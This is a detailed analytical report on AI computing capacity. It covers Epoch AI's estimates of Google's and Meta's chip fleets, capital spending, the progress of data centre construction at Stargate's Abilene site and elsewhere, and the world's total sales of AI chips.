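Google's fleet grew 3.7-fold in 2025, so a one-quarter lag means about 72 percent of its chips were running at the end of the year. A half-quarter lag gives 85 percent, and a two-quarter lag gives 52 percent. Meta's fleet grew 2.8-fold, so a one-quarter lag gives 77 percent. Epoch AI's medians, 69 percent for Google and 74 percent for Meta, are slightly lower, presumably because purchases sped up late in the year.

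Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little detailed evidence on the lag. CoreWeave's lag of three months, later cut to weeks, ran from hardware delivery to first revenue, so it excludes server assembly. CoreWeave is also a specialist whose income depends on fast installation.

GB200 racks overheated in early 2025, so an unusually small share of the chips sold was running in the first half of that year. This shows how badly a new product can distort the average. Epoch AI knows of no similar problem with the GB300. The episode matters less for Google than for Meta, because TPUs make up three-quarters of Google's fleet.

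Installation delays can't grow indefinitely, because customers who can't install their chips eventually stop buying more. So strong NVIDIA sales in one quarter are some evidence that customers installed the chips they had bought earlier.

An average lag can still mislead if some chips wait much longer than others. Suppose two-thirds of Google's chips waited a year and the rest started immediately. At the end of 2025, Google would be running a third of its fleet at that date plus two-thirds of its fleet from a year earlier, a total of 2.6 million H100e. Applying the typical one-year wait to every chip would give only 1.4 million.

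Google's lag is probably in the shorter half of Epoch AI's range. Ashkenazi said in March that Google tries to have chips ready when a data centre is finished, so that they don't sit in a warehouse for months. This was only a stated aim, but Google has a strong incentive to meet it because it is turning away cloud revenue. With a lag of half a quarter, Google would have had about 4.2 million H100e running and DeepMind about 1.9 million.

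### Meta's fleet and its lab

Epoch AI uses a similar method for Meta, but without any disclosed split between the lab and the rest of the company.

| Step | Median | 90 percent range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips owned | 1.84 million H100e | 1.42 to 2.37 million | NVIDIA's sales, analysts, Meta's capital spending |
| AMD chips owned | 0.46 million H100e | 0.34 to 0.61 million | Analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024 |
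| Total owned | 2.31 million H100e | 1.87 to 2.84 million | Sum |
| Share running | 74% | 62 to 91% | Deployment lag |
| Running fleet | 1.72 million H100e | 1.31 to 2.29 million | Product |
| The lab's share | 52% | 33 to 81% | Judgement |
| Rented chips | 0.09 million H100e | 0 to 0.28 million | Reported contracts |
| **The lab's total** | **1.00 million H100e** | **0.61 to 1.64 million** | |

The total leaves out MTIA, Meta's in-house chip, which Meta used in fairly small numbers in 2025.

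Meta came closest to disclosing the split in early 2025, when it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business" and not to generative AI. But the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI, so the statement is compatible with almost any split. In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of Meta's capital spending goes to AI and 51 percent to the core business. Since 30 percent of the total is not for AI, only 21 percent goes to AI for the core business. Generative AI gets the other 49 percent, or 70 percent of the AI spending. The core business could also have received far more than 51 percent, which would leave much less for generative AI.

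Meta also made the statement before its 2025 hiring campaign, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Industry commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that Meta used 50 to 60 percent of its GPUs for recommendations, and SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the capacity Meta added that year was for the lab. Epoch AI describes its own range as informal ("vibe-sy").

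The evidence for 2024 is firmer. Late that year Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it said it would use to train frontier models. The cluster was 18 percent of the 562,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta had running, so the lab's share is unlikely to have been much below a fifth. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 45 percent of the running total.

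Rented chips added little to Meta's computing capacity in 2025. Meta had signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius worth about $7 billion to $8 billion a year, but most of that capacity had not arrived. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 list two customers that each provided more than 10 percent of its $2 billion of revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. That would mean Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's full rate. Epoch AI assumes that Meta was spending about $1.1 billion a year on rented chips in total, with a one-in-four chance that it was spending nothing.

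### Recommending posts and advertisements

Most of the computing that Meta doesn't give to its lab goes to recommender systems. When someone opens Instagram or Facebook, software selects candidate posts and advertisements, and a model predicts how likely that person is to watch, click or buy. The app then shows the ones with the best scores. Meta makes trillions of AI recommendations a day, or hundreds for each of its roughly 3.6 billion daily users.

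Many of these models now use the transformer, the same basic design as language models. Meta's GEM is one of them, according to Epoch AI. Meta trains its large recommenders on thousands of GPUs, far fewer than the 100,000 in its frontier cluster, so much of their computing demand probably comes from running them for billions of people.

Companies have a strong reason to give chips to recommenders over other uses, because recommenders already earn money. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10 percent more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14 percent more for each, according to Meta (2026). Together these increases amount to growth of about 25 percent, in a business with more than $200 billion of yearly revenue. Finance chief Susan Li attributed part of the growth to AI, citing better recommendations and more time spent in the apps, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481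 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). She described the lab's work as creating opportunities for new revenue. If a few percent of advertising revenue depends on better recommendations, those recommendations bring in several billion dollars a year, enough to justify a very large allocation of chips.

### From chip counts to gigawatts and dollars

Meta used to give chip counts. In January 2024 it said it would buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs and end the year with about 600,000 H100e in total. It never confirmed whether it had done so.

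Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 829,000 H100e at the end of 2024 but had only 562,000 running. By that estimate, Meta comfortably met the goal if it included all purchased chips, but narrowly missed it if it included only running ones. The number of chips Meta bought is also in doubt, because the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought only 224,000 Hoppers in 2024, a third fewer than planned.

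Meta now describes its plans in gigawatts. When it set up a central organisation for computing in January 2026, Zuckerberg said it would build "tens of gigawatts this decade, and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time", according to TechRadar's *Meta sets up 'top-level' Compute initiative*. He gave no current total. The target for this decade could mean 20 GW or 90 GW, and it could refer to either IT power or facility power. Outsiders could at least try to check the 2024 goal, because it included a number and a date.

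### Capital spending in 2026

Both companies report capital spending every quarter. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and expected $195 billion to $205 billion for the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). It spent $91.4 billion in 2025. Meta spent $34.9 billion in the same quarter and expected $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, compared with $72 billion in 2025.

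Alphabet's reports also describe capacity in words. In July, Ashkenazi said the company was "still in a supply-constrained environment" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), much as Pichai had predicted in February.

Amazon has said that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. These equal about 920,000 H100e and would draw about 1.2 GW of IT power. The count excludes Amazon's many NVIDIA chips. Amazon accounted for an estimated 9 percent of NVIDIA's data centre revenue in 2025. It has the highest capital spending of the four companies, but a large minority of that pays for warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

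Microsoft's spending, about $110 billion in 2025, is easier to interpret because the company relies mainly on NVIDIA. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounts for 21 percent of NVIDIA's data centre revenue, more than any other customer. But Microsoft's capital spending doesn't include the chips it rents from smaller cloud companies. It was probably the customer that accounted for 72 percent of revenue at one of these companies, CoreWeave, in 2025.

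### How well spending measures capacity

Epoch AI's estimates make it possible to compare what Google and Meta spent in 2025 with the computing capacity they bought.

| 2025 | Google | Meta | Google relative to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $91.4 billion | $72 billion | 1.3 times |
| H100e bought | 3.6 million | 1.5 million | 2.4 times |
| Capital spending per H100e | $25,000 | $49,000 | 0.5 times |

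Google spent more than Meta, but its lead in computing capacity is much larger than the difference in spending suggests, mainly because TPUs cost Google less per unit of capacity than NVIDIA's chips cost Meta. Google paid about $12 billion to $13 billion for TPUs in 2025, or roughly $4,400 per H100e before servers, networks and buildings, while Meta bought most of its chips from NVIDIA. Spending is not a fully independent check on the capacity estimates, because Epoch AI used Meta's capital spending to raise its estimate of Meta's share of NVIDIA's sales from 11 to 13 percent.

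Companies also divide their spending differently. Alphabet puts about 60 percent of its technical spending into servers and 40 percent into data centres and networks. Oracle leases its data centres, so the "vast majority" of its capital spending pays for computing equipment. A billion dollars of spending therefore probably buys more chips at Oracle than at Meta.

Even within one company, the figure can change for reasons unrelated to computing capacity. Alphabet raised its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in April to include spending on Intersect, an energy and data centre developer it had acquired. Component prices and payment dates also affect the figure. Alphabet forecast about $75 billion for 2025 and spent $91 billion, and Ashkenazi explained that faster construction can bring forward spending from the next year, while delays postpone it.

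Two further changes in 2026 make Alphabet's computing capacity harder to estimate. According to Converge Digest (2026), Alphabet plans to use other companies' capacity as a stopgap, which gives it access to chips without the capital spending needed to buy them. It has also begun selling complete TPU systems to customers for their own data centres. Epoch AI counted every TPU as Google's through 2025 and will now have to subtract those sold to customers.

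Forecasts based on spending are therefore imprecise. At the 2025 ratios, $200 billion would buy Google 7.9 million H100e in 2026 and $140 billion would buy Meta 2.9 million. If both companies instead spent all the money on GB200 data centres, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, Google would get 6.4 million and Meta 4.5 million. Google would add 2.7 times as much capacity as Meta under the first assumption and 1.4 times as much under the second.

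Longer-term commitments are even harder to convert into chip counts. Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than five times its 2026 capital budget, and much of it is for future years, so it doesn't show how many chips are running now.

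## Planned data centres: what was announced and what was built

Companies usually describe a planned data centre by its final power, years before the last building opens. In September 2025, OpenAI and its partners put the planned capacity of their Stargate programme at nearly 7 gigawatts (GW). By the end of November 2026, only one of its US sites, in Abilene, Texas, appeared to be running, with an estimated 0.82 GW of IT power, or 1.15 GW of facility power. Large projects are more often late than cancelled. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month in 2026 when each of five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power, and all five were late.

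### From announcement to working chips

A company can announce a data centre while spending almost nothing. The SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) treats a project as speculative until it has at least two of land, a source of power, and permits. The table shows a project's stages, which often overlap.

| Stage | What outsiders can see | Reported or estimated time |
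|---|---|---|
| Land | Property records, cleared ground | Sometimes over 4 years from purchase to delivery |
| Power | Substation, gas turbines | 7 to 10 years for a grid connection in some cities |
| Permits | Public filings for buildings, generators and turbines | Varies by state and county |
| Buildings | Walls and roofs | A few months to a year |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | Rows of fans, generators | Most of the 5 to 9 months between roof and operation |
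| Chips and testing | Heat, fewer cars on site, company statements | About 3 months for the first building at Abilene |

Putting up a data centre's building is often quicker than equipping it. The developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts (MW) of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The walls went up very quickly, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that late deliveries and the installation of cooling and electrical equipment stretched the job to 10 or 11 months. They still consider that very fast for the industry.

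Large sites open one building at a time, so "operational" can refer to a small part of what was planned. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that Amazon's New Carlisle campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, with seven of its 30 planned buildings running.

### How outsiders measure a site

Researchers first have to find the site. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) used records to locate Microsoft's new data centre on the developer QTS's 615-acre campus in Georgia. Epoch AI also searches satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, which distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

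It then works out a building's power from its cooling equipment, as it did for Huawei's Horinger site, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 212 MW.

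A unit's real capacity can be half or twice what Epoch AI's model estimates, according to the product specifications. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimate with another one, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of the other, though Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

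Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Many Amazon buildings, including those at New Carlisle, have no visible cooling units, so estimates for them rely on permits, finished roofs and Amazon's statements about its chips.

Permits are the best source on future buildings, though plans change after filing. Permits for backup generators used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but they are becoming less reliable because many of the largest sites install too little backup to run at full load.

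### Abilene, worked through

Abilene is an unusually well-documented site. Its developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each of the eight buildings would hold 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. At 2,090 watts of IT power per GPU, that is 104.5 MW per building, close to Crusoe's figure of 103 MW. Epoch AI used six sources to estimate facility power, including the substations, gas turbines and chillers around the buildings. The resulting figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

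The eight buildings each have 103 MW of IT power, for a total of 824 MW. Their facility power is 147 MW each, or 1.18 GW in total, close to the 1.2 GW the partners had announced. At 2.53 H100e per GPU, the finished site has about 1.02 million H100e.

It is harder to tell when each building starts operating. The table is based on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, with facility power calculated using the site's PUE of 1.4.

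| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 | 144 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite image |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 | 288 | State filing, satellite image |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 | 577 | Inferred from images and an Oracle post |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 | 865 | Oracle's earnings call |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,154 | Extrapolated from the earlier buildings |

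In March, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reported that all the remaining buildings were scheduled to be finished by the middle of 2026. In July, the last two of the eight buildings had roofs but were still being fitted out. Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed the first six on 10 September but gave no date for the last two. The last confirmed figure is therefore 618 MW for six buildings, and 824 MW for all eight is a reasonable guess.

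Satellite images also misled Epoch AI. On 17 April, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene at 0.6 GW of facility power, on the assumption that four buildings were running. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which meant only two were. Epoch AI corrected its figure to about 0.3 GW, according to its *Changelog*. Oracle had already said in March that two buildings were running. The third and fourth looked complete from above by then, but an ordinary satellite image can't show whether the chips inside work.

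Infrared images can help show how much of a data centre is operating. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, a drone filmed six large tents that Meta uses as data centre buildings. The roof vents of four tents (67 percent) were hot, and the gas plant next to them appeared to be running at a similar share of its capacity, 69 percent.

### Stargate's other sites

OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate as a $500 billion programme in January 2025. That September they added five sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). By April 2026 Stargate had seven US sites with more than 9 GW planned. The figures below are for facility power. Epoch AI converted the 2 GW figure for Shackelford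 County from 1.4 GW of IT power.

| Site | Planned (GW) | Construction began | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Spring 2024 | Six buildings confirmed, eight estimated |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Summer 2025 | First building expected around January 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Late 2025 | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Summer 2025 | First building due for handover in October 2026 |
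| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Early 2026 | Foundations in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2025 | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Late 2025 | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

Fourteen months into the 36-month programme, Abilene's 1.15 GW is about a sixth of the capacity announced in September 2025. Most of the capacity was always going to open near the end, so this share doesn't mean the programme is failing. Epoch AI expected five of the sites to be complete at the end of 2028.

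Ground-breaking ceremonies are a poor guide to how far construction has progressed. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reported the ground-breaking in Michigan in June, three months after a satellite image had shown foundation work there.

The New Mexico site has the most doubtful schedule. In June, Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected completion at the end of 2028, and Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect power to reach the site before 2029.

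Permits can hold up a well-funded data centre project. The developers of one project planned two gas power plants, each just below the limit of 250 tons of pollutants a year, above which stricter rules apply. The state found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides. It received more than 7,000 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April the developers switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. Fuel cells still need gas, and the pipeline that would supply it had no route. New Mexico had refused to let it cross state land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review.

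OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand the Abilene data centre from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, which it had been negotiating since mid-2025. The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* reported in March 2026 that the talks had collapsed over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. Another reported reason was that power for the expansion would not be available for about a year, by which time NVIDIA would be selling Rubin chips.

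Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but Tom's Hardware points out that Oracle's statement covered the existing campus and a separate 4.5 GW agreement, not the expansion. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* quotes OpenAI's Sachin Katti, who confirmed that the company had considered expanding and "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". Microsoft has since taken a 900 MW site next to the campus. OpenAI's expansion could be listed as cancelled, but Crusoe is still building on the land for a different customer.

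Announced projects have meanwhile grown larger. In August, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI had leased a single campus with more planned power than all seven sites together. The campus would provide a third of the 30 GW that OpenAI wants by 2030.

### The five-site forecast

Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* gave the month each site would reach 1 GW and specified that this meant facility power, so its forecast is easier to check than most company targets. The table converts Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power to facility power, using a PUE for each site that ranges from 1.2 at New Carlisle to 1.4 at Abilene.

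| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | IT / facility power that month (MW) | IT / facility power, end of November 2026 (MW) | Reached 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January | 626 / 750 | 1,037 / 1,240 | March |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February | 239 / 320 | 1,246 / 1,680 | June |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March | 321 / 430 | 636 / 860 | No |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | 368 / 480 | 676 / 880 | Expected April 2027 |
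| Abilene (Oracle) | July | 412 / 580 | 824 / 1,150 | November, unconfirmed |

At the end of November, three of the five sites had probably passed 1 GW of facility power, and two had passed 1 GW of IT power. The three were two to four months late. Epoch AI has since estimated that its dates for record-setting sites are right to within three months about 80 percent of the time. Only New Carlisle was within that margin, so the forecast was too optimistic about timing.

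Fayetteville appears to have fallen short of 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI had called the site "borderline", and its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now treats it as complete at 636 MW of IT power. That estimate could be off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, so the finished site could have 1 GW of facility power. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but their tenant is unknown.

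Prometheus is late mainly because it lacks electricity. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes 12 tents in the northern part of the site that looked complete in August but had no power plant running to supply them. Epoch AI estimated that the plants for six of them would be ready by the end of November. Part of the shortfall comes from a correction in April, when Epoch AI removed several buildings from its estimate after an industry expert said Meta did not use them for AI.

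Mixing IT power with facility power can make a finished site look incomplete. The map in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* lists Fayetteville at 636 MW "now" and 859 MW "planned", with a completion date five months before the page's last update. The site is finished, and 636 MW is its IT power while 859 MW is its facility power.

### The record for the largest site

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The table uses the latest estimates for each site.

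| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion (Nebraska) | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fayetteville | 388,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

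Epoch AI's original list also ranked Prometheus first twice in 2026, but the newer estimates for that site are too low for it to have held the record. The trend still holds after this correction. The record grew almost 15-fold in the 27 months from the opening of Colossus 1 to November 2026, doubling every seven months.

The growth rate is uncertain because there are so few data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and capacities within their likely errors, most estimates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which correspond to doubling times of ten and five months.

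Better chips account for part of the growth. Colossus 2 has about 8.6 times the IT power that Colossus 1 had when it opened, and its chips do 1.7 times as much work per megawatt. The largest data centre may not be the largest training cluster, because an owner can divide a site between several jobs or customers.

Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, about 30 percent fewer than the trend would predict.

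### Where "half of US data centres" came from

In April 2026 many outlets reported that about half of the US data centres planned for the year had been delayed or cancelled. The claim comes from a February report by Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects. The firm estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity planned worldwide for 2026 was unlikely to open that year. It reported that at least 16 GW was due, of which about 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced.

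On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about shortages of electrical equipment in the United States. The next day, Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) summarised the article as saying that nearly half of the year's projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled". The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* wrote that nearly half "are being" delayed or cancelled. The headline of TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* described them as "canceled or delayed", but the article called this likely and put the share at a third to a half.

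Retellings thus turned a global forecast of delays into a statement of fact about American cancellations, using just the top of its range, 50 percent. Sightline had counted only nine cancelled projects, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed*. Even if 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW slipped, 8 to 11 GW would still open in 2026, more than the record of nearly 6 GW set in 2025. In Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), a Sightline analyst said 2026 was on track to beat that record.

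Knuhtsen and colleagues think even the original estimate was misleading. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, and most of the "announced" capacity never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Their own forecast for hyperscalers' North American sites at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent in six months.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells that forecast and that outsiders can't inspect it. But Epoch AI's public estimates support SemiAnalysis's main point. The five sites in the forecast above added about 3.9 GW of facility power between the end of 2025 and November 2026. That is most of Sightline's 5 GW for the whole world, and Epoch AI tracks more than 90 other sites, so Sightline's figure for construction was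 almost certainly too low. Its warning about delay was sounder, since all five sites were behind the dates an informed outsider had expected.

### Power and equipment

Power is the most common cause of serious delay. A large transformer took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take up to five years, while developers want to finish a data centre in under 18 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several major manufacturers have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main product lines. Large developers respond by ordering equipment before they have designed the building and paying deposits to hold their place, which pushes smaller companies back in the queue.

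The queues for grid connections also contain many projects that nobody will build. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, almost five times the state's record demand. Developers often apply in several places at once and build where they get permission first. Texas now requires developers to prove they control the site and pay a study fee of at least $100,000, and speculative requests have begun to slow.

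Some developers build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants. According to Latitude Media, only 3 percent of the data centres due in 2026 were planned to rely entirely on their own power. Private gas plants can also be delayed by waits for permits, pipelines or turbines, as New Mexico and Prometheus show.

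### Local opposition and the developers' reply

In a March 2026 Gallup survey cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. Residents object mainly to the demand for electricity and water, the noise and the secrecy of the negotiations. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and residents of Saline Township have complained about the Stargate site there.

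Researchers disagree about how much capacity opposition has stopped. The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry* reports that the research group Data Center Watch counted at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that opposition disrupted in the second quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that opposition mostly stops projects that existed only on paper. At least 12 states had considered a moratorium on new construction by April, but the places that had passed one had no large projects. Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned.

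The November midterm elections weakened that argument. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, wants an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Texas has 15 of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state. It also has three of Stargate's seven sites, with a combined planned capacity of 4.4 GW. A ban on new construction might spare buildings that already have permits, but it could stop later phases.

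OpenAI responded two days after the vote with a plan it said it had been preparing for months. It promised to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need, to use less power when demand peaks, and to mostly stop signing non-disclosure agreements with public officials. The promise about non-disclosure agreements covers only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026). It would probably not apply to the Stargate sites now under construction, because other companies own and build them.

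OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that some projects might be delayed. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep building, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. OpenAI also promised to publish every site's electricity use, which would let outsiders check their estimates against metered power for the first time.

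## Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips from sales, because a handful of companies design nearly all of them. Adding up data centres can't give a world total, because the ones outsiders have measured hold only a minority of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The total roughly tripled that year, but sales have grown more slowly since the boom of 2023.

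### From revenue to chips

For most sellers, the count divides revenue by price, separately for each chip model and quarter:

**H100e sold = (revenue from the model ÷ average price) × H100e per chip**

NVIDIA reports its revenue from data centre computing every quarter but doesn't consistently split it by chip model, so Epoch AI infers the split from remarks on earnings calls. In the quarter ending January 2025, for example, NVIDIA sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips, at an estimated $33,000 to $42,000 each. At $37,000, that comes to about 297,000 GPUs, or 750,000 H100e. Two of the quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about two-thirds of these chips count towards that year.

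NVIDIA has provided one good check on Epoch AI's count. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells outside China. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is only 2 percent lower than Huang's in GPUs but about 7 percent lower in H100e, because it counts fewer Blackwells, which are faster than Hoppers.

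For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts with the revenue of their supplier, Broadcom, which sold about $20 billion of AI chips in 2025. Custom processors made up roughly 65 percent of that, and Google bought about 90 percent of those, which puts its spending at around $12 billion. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of its silicon, memory and packaging and divides by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. An Ironwood TPU costs about $5,000 to make, so at a 60 percent margin it would sell for $12,500. One research firm puts the price at $8,000, which would mean Google got about 1.5 times as many Ironwoods for the same money.

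The mix of TPU models matters even more than the price. Google paid roughly $4,400 per H100e for the TPU v6e but about $13,600 for the older v5e, so the same spending buys about three times as much capacity with the newer chip. Epoch AI's estimate of the mix relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts, which outsiders can't check.

The count now uses Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Before Amazon disclosed it, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million from the size of Amazon's data centres, and wrote in a note in its January data that it was "relatively confident" the number exceeded 2 million. The correction lowered the count by about 0.7 million H100e.

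Epoch AI relies on analysts for Huawei's numbers, and their estimates of its 910C output in 2025 range from 300,000 to 653,000 chips. Epoch AI uses 600,000 because the highest estimate, from SemiAnalysis, is also the most detailed. AMD's accounts combine AI chips with ordinary processors, but the company said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

The table combines Epoch AI's January data, which runs to September 2025, with fourth-quarter figures from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the largest sellers. The Amazon row uses the corrected number and adds about 0.2 million H100e for older chips, a high estimate.

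| Designer | Main basis | H100e sold by the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Revenue ÷ price | 13.6 million | 67% |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue ÷ estimated price | 3.8 million | 18% |
| AMD | Estimated revenue ÷ price | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Amazon | Company disclosure | 1.1 million | 5% |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | 0.7 million | 3% |
| Total | | 20.4 million | |

### The total and its growth

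Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the combined computing capacity of the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City.

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, sales double every seven months, or every six to eight months across the interval.

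Growth in AI chip sales has slowed since 2023, which a single growth rate doesn't show. Data from before 2024 cover only NVIDIA and Google, whose combined fourth-quarter sales rose about sixfold in 2023, 2.9-fold in 2024 and 2.6-fold in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

At that pace, sellers would have gone from adding 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to adding about 22 million over the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million at the end of September. This is an extrapolation, but TPU shipments roughly fit it. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.98 million three quarters earlier, which is equivalent to growing 2.6-fold a year. Nearly all of that increase came in the last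 of the three quarters, so a smooth curve can be well off for any single quarter.

### Counting machines instead of sales

Pilz and colleagues took a different approach in 2025, looking for individual AI supercomputers in company announcements, the TOP500 list and records of notable AI models. They found just over 500 from 2019 to 2025. To qualify, a machine had to sit on one campus, use chips suited to AI, and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time.

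The growth estimates are based on the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance rose 2.5-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so each accounted for about half of the growth. Chips in these machines improved faster than AI chips in general, which gained about 1.4-fold a year at 16-bit precision, because the leading machines tend to use the best chips available.

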